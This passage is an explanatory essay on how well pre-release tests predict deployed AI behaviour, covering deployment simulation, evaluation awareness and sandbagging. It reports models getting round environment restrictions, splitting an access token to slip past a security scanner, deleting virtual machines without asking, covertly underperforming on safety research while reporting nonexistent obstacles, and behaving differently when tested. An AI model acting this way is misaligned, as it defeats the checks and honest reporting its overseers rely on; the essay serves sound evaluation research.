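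old / real = (old / own) × (own / real)

The first factor on the right reflects the change in messages, because both simulations use the same model and simulated environment. The second reflects the environment, because both rates come from the same model with the same kind of messages. Suppose that a behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in real use, 10 times in the simulation with GPT-5.4's own messages and 8 times in the one with GPT-5.2's. The forecast of 8 is then too low by a factor of 3.75, the product of 3 for the environment and 1.25 for the messages. The two factors can also partly cancel. If the forecast had been 20, the change in messages would have made it too high by a factor of 2, but overall it would have been too low by a factor of only 1.5.

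The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT users, a problem they have since fixed. They had expected changes in users' messages to matter more.

This is encouraging, because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But each model followed the last within months and belonged to the same series, so users had little reason to change their habits. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if a new model were suddenly much more capable.

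Behaviour also varied while a single model was in use. The rate of a typical behaviour changed more from week to week than from one release to the next. This may be because people ask different things at different times, for example when schools are open, but OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those months. The researchers now think it may be better to use only the most recent conversations than to collect them over a long period.

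OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later family of models, gives a median error of only 1.2 for an improved version of the simulation. This figure comes from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations, so it measures the accuracy of the simulated environment, not of a forecast. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation in the meantime.

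The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, would produce about 40 per cent more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40 per cent fewer disallowed replies on mental health. OpenAI singled out these two changes using a test that would also flag a difference due to chance alone 1 time in 10. The company compared several behaviours, so one of the two changes could easily be a false alarm.

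### Rare failures and new abilities

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including the failure. By the rule of three, a 95 per cent chance would require about 30 million conversations. Yet on a service with 100 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times daily. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit for these experiments at about 1 case in 200,000 messages.

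New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common still to be detected, because somebody has to notice them. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would reveal any new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 conversations. They could be confident of seeing a behaviour that often only if it would produce about 20 cases on average, so they could rule out only behaviours with a rate above about 3 in 100,000. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4. The researchers also applied the method to older data and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. That was the only new misbehaviour they know of in these releases, so this success is weak evidence about how many others the audit would catch.

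Testers can find rare failures more efficiently if they know where to look. Suppose a model fails only in conversations about explosives, which make up 1 in 1,000 conversations, and fails in 1 in 10,000 of those, or 1 in 10 million conversations overall. If testers replay 100,000 conversations about explosives, they can expect about 10 failures. They multiply the failure rate by 1/1,000 to get the rate for all conversations, much as the railway engineers corrected for testing refunds too often. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future versions. But someone must first suspect that explosives are the problem, and if the failures happen in conversations about gardening, the extra tests will miss them.

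Old conversations also can't show how a model will use an ability that its predecessor lacked. If the current model can't make payments, few users will ask it to pay their bills, so a simulation built from their messages may contain no payments, however many messages the researchers replay. The test would then lack relevant cases, just as the scan-reading program's tests included no children.

### Public conversations as a substitute

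Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers let people use two older OpenAI models for free if they agreed to have their anonymised chats published. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether these chats could stand in for private ones. Both work at OpenAI and took part in the study of deployment simulation.

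Researchers picked about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies, and counted how often 19 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. They then compared these rates with those in real ChatGPT use. The correlation was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but not 20 cases in 100,000 from 60.

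The WildChat conversations were useful despite their age. About two thirds of those sampled contained no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. GPT-5.1 still showed calculator hacking on them about as often as in real use, although the old models in the original chats did not do this. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their estimates of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations.

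For the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or about having finished work, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few very large misses may account for much of this difference, because the average error for all eight kinds of misalignment (these six and two others) was a factor of only about 3.6. The comparison was still with ChatGPT conversations, few of which involve long tasks with tools, so WildChat might be an even worse guide to models that mostly work as agents.

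Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. Sheahan and Carroll therefore repeated the grading without the reasoning, and the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because such concealment is hard to detect if the grader can't see the uncertainty expressed in the reasoning.

Because WildChat is public, researchers can also use it to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of its prompts on 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether anything was wrong with each reply. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic that stages conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. Ordinary chats might therefore reveal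 something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that common failures such as made-up facts might instead largely determine Petri's overall scores. They don't know which explanation is right.

Outsiders can use WildChat to run such tests, but they cannot check how accurate the results are. Sheahan and Carroll could measure the accuracy only because OpenAI let them compare the results with private data. Nobody has published such a comparison for other companies' models, so an outsider who uses WildChat to estimate how often one of those models misbehaves has to assume that the method is as accurate as it was for OpenAI's models.

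### From chats to long tasks

A model that behaves well in conversation may behave badly when it can act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models that could only write text with the same models given tools, keeping the prompts and rules the same. It reports that adding tools changed how safely the models behaved, and that the effect differed between models. The experiment covered only one field of use in a simple simulated setting.

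It also distinguishes between what a model writes, what it tries to do and what happens. Suppose an agent with access to a company's accounts writes that it won't make a forbidden transfer, then attempts the transfer anyway, and the bank's software blocks it. A tester who reads only the text would pass the agent, and so would one who checks only the account balance. The attempt matters because another bank's software may not block the transfer.

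In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar gap in a study of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get a high score in training without doing the task properly. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. After the researchers gave it safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chats, it behaved well in similar tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. The study shows that a model can pass a large and careful set of chat tests and still be unsafe as an agent, but not how common this gap is, because the researchers had deliberately taught the model about ways to cheat.

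Tests for agents exist, but they are often short or measure something other than how an agent acts. *ANCHOR* (2026), which bases its own test tasks on real legal cases, criticizes many earlier tests for fixing the agent's sequence of actions in advance or using tasks that take only a few steps, such as 15 in a test called OS-Harm. Other tests, such as R-Judge, only have the model judge whether records of other agents' actions were unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than 5 of the 21 models with valid results. The program scores this well because it catches every unsafe record, which the measure rewards, and because about half of the records are unsafe, so about half of its answers are right. A company that chose an agent by this score could easily pick the wrong one.

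The length of a test matters even if every step is equally risky. Suppose an agent does something it shouldn't on 1 step in 1,000. About 1.5 per cent of 15-step tasks will include such a step, compared with 45 per cent of 600-step tasks. If the risk per step stayed the same, testers could calculate the second figure from the first. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, so the risk may rise as a task goes on.

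The article, from July 2026, describes what happened when OpenAI's staff used an unreleased model that can work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible for a public contest. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, which said to submit them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. Restrictions on its working environment should have prevented this, and earlier models had given up at this point, but after about an hour this model found a way round the restrictions and published its results. A half-hour test would have recorded no violation.

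In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it because its code contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two pieces that were joined only when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. A tester who looked at each step separately might find nothing wrong with a program that joins two pieces of text.

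OpenAI had not found these problems in its tests before it let staff use the model. It suspended access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited access with additional safeguards. The company concluded that tests are most useful when they match the mix and length of the tasks a model will do in real use, and that no fixed set of tests can cover everything.

### Simulating the tools

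Replaying a long task is harder than replaying a chat. To replay a task in which an agent deleted a file, researchers need a copy of the computer as it was before the deletion. They can't let an untested model work on real systems instead, because it could do the damage they want to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent tries to open a file or search a website, this model writes the result. The researchers tested the approach on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. To make the results realistic, they gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of earlier tool results, and read-only access to some online services.

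They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the additional material, it mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. This is a good result, but a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 misses. The record of the original task also helps less when a new model approaches the task differently from the old one, which is when the simulation is most informative.

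Deployment simulation produced many of the examples of misbehaviour in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In one case, a user had given the model permission to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a larger one. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and shut down programs running on them. A tester might never have thought to check what the model would do if the machines were missing.

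Realistic tests of long tasks are also slow. By the rule of three, an agent must complete 3,000 tasks without a failure to show that its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If each task lasts a week, that would take about 58 years of running time. A company could run many tasks at once, but it would have to simulate the tools for all of them and check hundreds of steps in each. If it could run only 100 tasks and the agent failed none of them, the company would know only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent.

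## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. In these tests, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a laboratory test, the emission controls worked fully. In normal driving the controls were much less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

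By 2014, researchers at West Virginia University had come across the difference while driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta gave off 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and issued a software update, but California's regulator tested updated cars and found they still polluted too much on the road.

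The laboratory results were accurate, and repeating the tests would not have revealed the problem. Regulators had to test cars where people drive them. Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have also had to pass a test of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads in towns, in the country and on motorways. Traffic makes every trip different, so software can't recognize the test by looking for a fixed schedule of speeds.

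A car may pollute more on the road than in the laboratory because it recognises the test, or because the laboratory schedule is gentler than real driving, which partly explains why many other diesels also polluted more on the road. An engineer can separate these explanations by changing a detail that should not affect emissions. For example, she could run the same schedule on the rollers but send the software a false signal that the steering wheel is turning. If emissions jump, the software is reacting to signs of a test. Researchers now use the same kind of experiment on language models.

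### Behaviour that nobody wrote in

People wrote Volkswagen's rule, and investigators could find it in the code. A trained model can come to behave differently in tests than in real use without anyone planning it, much as a network can learn to detect rulers instead of melanomas. Developers train language models partly on tasks that software grades automatically. Many of these tasks share features such as exam-style wording or a set place for the answer, and a model can learn habits that those features trigger.

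Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an example from Anthropic. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues reported that they had deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, to learn what harm such tasks do. The model cheated on graded tasks. On requests unrelated to grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with requests like that if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Nobody had written a rule linking grades to misbehaviour. The model also differed from Volkswagen's cars in that it behaved worse, not better, when it appeared to be in a test.

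### Two systems with the same results

Suppose chatbot A never gives dangerous advice, while chatbot B gives it to 1 user in 100 but never in a test, because it recognises every test. Both chatbots pass every test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) generalises this to policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. If two policies produce the same distribution of test results, no test result is evidence that a system follows one rather than the other.

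Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

Suppose a tester starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A. Both chatbots are certain to pass, so passing doesn't change the odds, which remain 9 to 1 even after a million tests. Tests can still reveal faults, because a single piece of dangerous advice would rule out A. They can also show how often a system follows the rules under test conditions, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges.

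The result assumes that the tester runs a finite number of tests and sees only behaviour, that the model receives some signal distinguishing tests from real use, and that the policies under consideration include one that uses this signal. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* supports the result with a small language model that follows the rules perfectly when the prompt openly signals a test, but less dependably when the prompt only implies one. This shows that such a policy is possible in a real model, but not how likely one is to arise in ordinary training.

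The mathematical result alone is no reason for alarm, since it applies even to a hypothetical bridge that holds up only while somebody is looking. But unlike a bridge, which cannot detect an inspector, a language model does receive signs that it is being tested. How much the result matters for real models therefore depends on how reliably they detect those signs and whether their behaviour changes when they do.

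### When recognition is imperfect

Chatbot B passes every test only because it recognises them all. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it takes for real and in none of those it takes for tests, and that it fails to recognise 5 per cent of tests. It then misbehaves in 0.5 per cent of tests (0.1 × 0.05), and its chance of passing 600 independent tests is about 5 per cent (0.995 to the power of 600). If it fails to recognise only 0.1 per cent of tests, that chance rises to 94 per cent.

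| Share of tests the model takes for real | Misbehaviour in tests | Chance of passing 600 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | practically none | 29 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 5% | about 600 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 55% | about 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 94% | about 30,000 |

If the model in the last row passes 600 tests, the rule of three suggests a failure rate below 1 in 200, even though the model fails about 1 time in 10 in real use. Testers have a chance of catching a model that sometimes fails to recognize a test, but they may need a great many tests.

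Testers also need tests that the model recognises or misses independently of one another. A model that fails to recognise 1 test in 20 might occasionally overlook the signs in any test, in which case running one test many times will help. But it might instead always recognise 19 kinds of test and always miss the twentieth. A tester who ran a single kind of test 600 times would then most likely have picked one that the model always recognises, and she would see no misbehaviour.

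There is a simple limit on how far test results and real behaviour can diverge. Call the misbehaviour rate in real use r and the rate in tests t. Imagine an observer who sees an even mix of tests and real cases and has to say which is which. She could say "real" whenever the model misbehaves and "test" whenever it doesn't. She would be right in a share r of the real cases and a share 1 − t of the tests, so her overall accuracy would be

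½r + ½(1 − t) = ½ + ½(r − t)

The model's behaviour can reflect only the information that reaches the model. So this way of guessing can't be more accurate than the best possible guess from the same information. If the accuracy of that best guess is a, then

r − t ≤ 2a − 1

If the best guess is right 55 per cent of the time, the two rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. At 99 per cent, they can differ by 98 points, so the limit guarantees almost nothing. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) derives a related limit from how much information about the test is in the parts of the model that shape its decisions. Like Ben-David's limit for distribution shift, these formulas set a maximum for the gap but don't estimate its actual size.

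Weak signs can also add up. Suppose each step of a long task contains a small oddity that is 1.2 times as likely in a test as in real use. One such oddity is weak evidence of a test, but 30 of them together, if independent, are about 237 times as likely in a test as in real use. Long agent tasks may therefore be harder to disguise as real use than short chats.

### How well do models recognise tests?

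Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, whether or not it then acts differently. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early attempt by Needham and colleagues in 2025 to measure it. They showed nine models 1,000 records of chats and agent tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. On chats, the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77, while people scored 0.81. Models recognised some tests by their formatting or made-up web pages, and some models named the benchmark. The models also labelled real conversations as tests too often.

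Williams and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, for their study of deployment simulation, in which a new model continues real conversations. They gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it which ones came from tests. It classed between 98.9 and 100 per cent of records from standard tests as tests, depending on the kind of test, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.12 per cent of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a particular file name. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or getting help with schoolwork.

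The tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works towards aims that its users don't share, were among the easiest to recognise. The detector missed only about 1 in 10,000 of them. If a model recognised these tests as well as the detector did, and misbehaved in 10 per cent of the cases it took for real, it would have a 99.4 per cent chance of passing all 600 tests in a set of that size. In practice a model might recognise fewer tests, because the detector saw the complete record and was asked whether it was a test, whereas a model in the middle of a task sees only what has happened so far.

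A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test could pass without being certain that it was in one. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are tests. The detector would flag nearly all 100, but also about 5,400 real conversations, so only about 1 in 55 flagged conversations would be a test. A model that behaved well in every flagged conversation would pass almost every time, and would have to behave well in only about 5 per cent of real conversations.

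Recognising a test when asked is different from mentioning it unasked. Williams and colleagues also checked how often GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. They separately counted *metagaming*, or reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the work.

| Records | Classed as tests when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
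|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |

A researcher who looked only for explicit mentions of a test would conclude that GPT-5.2 recognised hardly any of the tests for reward hacking. Either the model could have recognised the others but didn't consider whether they were tests, or it recognised them without writing that down. The written reasoning doesn't show which.

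The results for simulated conversations are reassuring, because the detector flagged them about as often as real ones. But the limit on the gap between tests and real use depends on how accurately the best possible guess could tell the two apart. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also warns that the next generation of models may easily recognize a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous one. Even when a task comes from real use, a model can tell that it is being tested if the simulated tools return inconsistent results.

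More recent reports suggest that recognition of tests is increasing. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage from the company's safety report quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

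### Weakening the signs inside a model

A model that recognises tests might produce the same results if it did not. Anthropic tried to find out whether recognition made a difference before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In about 13 per cent of the conversations in an automated audit, the model remarked that it seemed to be in a test. According to its system card, or safety report, it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. But recognising the test may not have caused the good behaviour, because the most artificial scenarios might also have been the ones in which any model would behave well.

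The researchers therefore intervened inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers at each step. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that were stronger when the text looked like a test, then weakened those patterns while the model worked on the same scenarios as before. This is like sending a car's software a false signal from the steering wheel. In some of the tests, the model misbehaved more often, and the content of the scenarios could not explain the difference because it had not changed.

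The experiment is good evidence that some of the model's favourable test results depended on signs of a test, but weaker evidence about how the model behaved with real users. A pattern that is stronger in tests may also represent other information, such as that a story is implausible or a request is suspicious, so weakening it could make the model less cautious in general. Any crude interference might also make a model behave worse, which researchers can partly check by disturbing other patterns to the same degree. Even if this check found no problem, the experiment would show how the model behaves in an invented scenario without the signs of a test, not in a real conversation.

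Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, likewise say that models' recognition that they are being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. With Sonnet 4.5, it seems to have made the results look better than they should. A larger comparison with real use found the opposite, so the same effect can't be assumed for every model.

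### Worse in the test than in real use

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published through OpenAI in November 2026, Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in real work. The study concerned agents that come across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might find a note in one folder saying that the accounts department still needs the files. An agent that respects the warning leaves the folder alone or asks before deleting it.

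For the comparison, the researchers looked for similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases.

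A company that relied on the test would have expected more failures than occurred. That is the reverse of the Volkswagen case, and it is hard to explain if models behave well whenever they recognise a test.

What the models thought the test was for seems to explain much of this. The test was meant to show whether they respect warnings, and they succeeded in 61.3 per cent of the runs where they named this purpose in their reasoning. In other runs, they named nearly the opposite purpose, testing whether the agent could resist prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a file or on a web page so that an agent will follow them instead of its user's. The models succeeded in only 22.8 per cent of these runs. The overall success rate was 46.1 per cent.

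The mistake is understandable in the example of the disk. Ignoring the note about the accounts department and finishing the job is the right response if the note is a planted instruction, but could destroy somebody's records if it is a genuine warning. Similarly, a learner driver who would brake if a friend shouted a warning may ignore the same warning from an examiner, because he believes the examiner is checking whether he can be distracted.

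These percentages alone do not show that the wrong guess caused the failures, because some of the warnings may have been badly worded, leading models both to misread their purpose and to ignore them. So Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct or the incorrect purpose changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. Within the test, beliefs about its purpose therefore affect behaviour, apparently much more than knowing only that it is a test.

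The comparison with real use is less certain. The researchers only roughly matched test cases with real ones. If real warnings are usually clearer than the ones in the test, some of the gap comes from an unrepresentative test, not from recognition. The researchers also studied only six models, all from one company. The gaps were largest in the models that most often named a wrong purpose, which fits the researchers' explanation, but with so few models such a pattern can easily arise by chance.

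A test that makes models look worse than they are can lead a company to choose the wrong one if it underrates some models more than others. Suppose model A respects warnings in 45 per cent of test cases and model B in 60 per cent. If A does 37 points better in real use and B only 10 points better, A respects 82 per cent of real warnings and B 70 per cent. A company relying on the test would pick B, the worse model. OpenAI reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use as well, so the test was still useful for comparing models, even though it was a poor guide to how often each would fail.

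In up to 23.5 per cent of the real cases, a model working for an actual user mentioned that it might be in a test. Some of these models may also have mistaken a genuine warning for a planted one. Such mistakes would affect people's files, and more realistic tests would not prevent them.

### A model that takes fewer shortcuts when told of a test

Another result from November 2026 points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a *honeypot*, a test that contains a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when one added sentence told it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence reduced the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only slightly, from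 57 to 53 per cent.

The author calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Because such runs are expensive, it measured the effect of only one sentence in one environment, which the author chose as the most telling from earlier work. The author originally described the model as paranoid in the post's title, but changed the title after a reader's comment cast doubt on that description.

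The result may conflict less with OpenAI's study than it seems to. In that study, telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did make a difference. The sentence given to Fable 5.2 did some of both, because it mentioned a benchmark of *behaviour*, which suggests that how an agent reaches its result also counts. A model that made this inference would have a reason to avoid the shortcut. Repeating the experiment with a sentence that mentions a benchmark but not what it measures could test this explanation.

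peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of honeypots, where it cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on average, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. That looked like a big improvement in honesty. But on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw, Fable 5.2 did exploit it. The author's impression is that it misleads users and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and is better only where the trap is easy to recognise. If this is right, anyone who compared the two models on honeypots alone would think that Fable 5.2 was three times as honest. One ordinary task is not enough to establish it, though.

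### Recognising, reacting and deceiving

Recognising a test is not a fault in itself. A shop assistant may recognise a mystery shopper and still serve her like everyone else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term *evaluation invariance* for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Under Anthropic's published principles for Claude, the model may say that it suspects a test, but it should act as if the consequences might be real. A model that always did so would satisfy the fourth condition even if it recognised every test.

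Companies report more about whether models recognise tests than about how this affects the results. According to cheema, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43 per cent of the conversations in an automated audit, signs inside the model connected its recognition of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that the card gives little or no information about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because the audit was too favourable if the model behaved better in those conversations, and too harsh if it behaved worse, as OpenAI's models did with warnings. The results may be about right if recognition mostly affected harmless choices, such as whether to mention the test.

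A model that behaves differently when it is tested is not necessarily trying to deceive anyone. Santos-Grueiro separates *fragility*, in which a model has learned to respond to accidental features of tests, from *strategic dependence*, in which it uses those features to pursue different aims in tests and in real use. The two can look the same from outside. A model that is more polite whenever a question has numbered answers might have learned this from polite exam papers, without having any aim.

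It can be hard to tell why a model underperforms. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that did not exist when it worked on safety research. They then gave it matching programming tasks, described either as capabilities work or as safety research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that the model completed about 16 per cent of the hidden requirements in the capabilities version and about 10 per cent in the safety version. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly. Marcus Williams, who led the study of deployment simulation, says there is no evidence of a strategy. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Adding an instruction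 to be careful widened the gap by half, which may fit his explanation but does not rule out others.

Someone who only wants to predict how often a model will fail may not care whether it behaves differently in tests on purpose, because the same gap between tests and real use causes the same number of failures. The model's intentions do matter to testers who want to reduce that gap. If the model reacts by accident to exam-style wording, they can rewrite the questions and the gap should shrink. But if it distinguishes tests from real use to pass the tests, it may rely on some other sign once the wording is gone.

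Intentions also matter in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. Deliberately underperforming is called *sandbagging*. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari writes that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers that a model might sandbag to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. People could also instruct a model to sandbag. Anthropic adds in the report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, because the methods for measuring recognition are imperfect. A low score from a model that may be sandbagging shows only that its ability is at least that high.

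Developers might try training models not to react to signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro tried this with two openly available models in three artificial settings, one involving flattery. The training made it harder to tell from a model's internal numbers whether it was in a test or in real use. It also reduced the misbehaviour that depended on this distinction, with no measurable loss of performance on the tasks. In some cases, however, the distinction was still readable after the misbehaviour had stopped. In others, the misbehaviour disappeared and then came back as the training pressure increased. A developer who tested such a model while the misbehaviour was absent could wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

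## What can make up for what tests miss?

Carmakers crash cars into walls to learn what would happen in a real collision. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky (2022), who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wishes AI safety research could work like this. Test drivers also take new cars onto quiet roads, where a steering fault will probably show up. If they miss a fault, the worst result is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. But Karnofsky fears that AI systems may one day be able to take control away from people altogether. Nobody could recall a system that had done so, or safely test beforehand what it would do with a real opportunity.

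### Failures that cannot be repeated

Karnofsky gives four reasons why a system that looks safe in tests might not be. He names one after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean until investigators concluded that he had used drugs throughout his career. If developers change how they train a model and then see less deception, the model may have become more honest or just better at not getting caught. He names another after King Lear, whose daughters flatter him until he has given them his kingdom. A model might likewise behave well only as long as people can switch it off. Karnofsky points out that the Volkswagen case was easier because researchers could drive the cars on real roads.

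He also compares safety research to studying human medicine on laboratory mice, because the models of 2022 were mostly too weak to show the behaviour that worried him. This is less of a problem now that researchers can study models that mislead their users. His remaining worry is that methods that worked on earlier models could fail on systems far more capable than people without anyone noticing.

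In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates inputs that are safe to test from dangerous ones, which give the system the option of doing something catastrophic. Developers have to infer from the safe inputs how the system will behave on the dangerous ones, where they can't learn from a failure. Carlsmith calls this central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". *Generalization and caution agenda* describes the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as a critical kind of distribution shift. Testing more safe inputs still leaves out the dangerous ones, as the test of the scan-reading program left out children.

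Carlsmith does not think the limits of testing alone make the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him, although Bob has never had a good opportunity to, and the moon landing succeeded on the first attempt. A system also needs to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it will meet, not in every conceivable one. But his confidence in Bob comes from a lifetime of experience with people, and the moon landing's engineers understood the physics and had rehearsed most of the steps on earlier flights.

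He lists five things that make the inference harder with AI. People may be unable to judge whether a model behaved well even in a safe test, for example because its work is too complicated to follow. They may recognise bad behaviour but not know how to train it away. Some inputs are unavailable, such as a large supply of tasks that take months. The model may work against the tests. People also do not understand its internal processes. As models become more capable and more dangerous, fewer situations are safe to test them in, so tests may provide less evidence.

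In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith is more hopeful about strange systems. Image classifiers make errors that no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. He thinks models with strange motives might also be safe enough. This is a fair answer to the view that a model must resemble a person to be reliable. But a classifier can be useful despite occasional mistakes. A system that rejected a catastrophic option 999 times out of 1,000 would have about a 63 per cent chance of taking it at least once in 1,000 independent opportunities.

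### Smaller failures as warnings

A defender of testing can reply that many dangers first appear as smaller failures. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) discusses a related view, that safety will "take care of itself" because people will pay for more of it as they use AI for more important work. According to the essay, this is partly true, but markets and institutions take time to adapt, and technical research also takes time.

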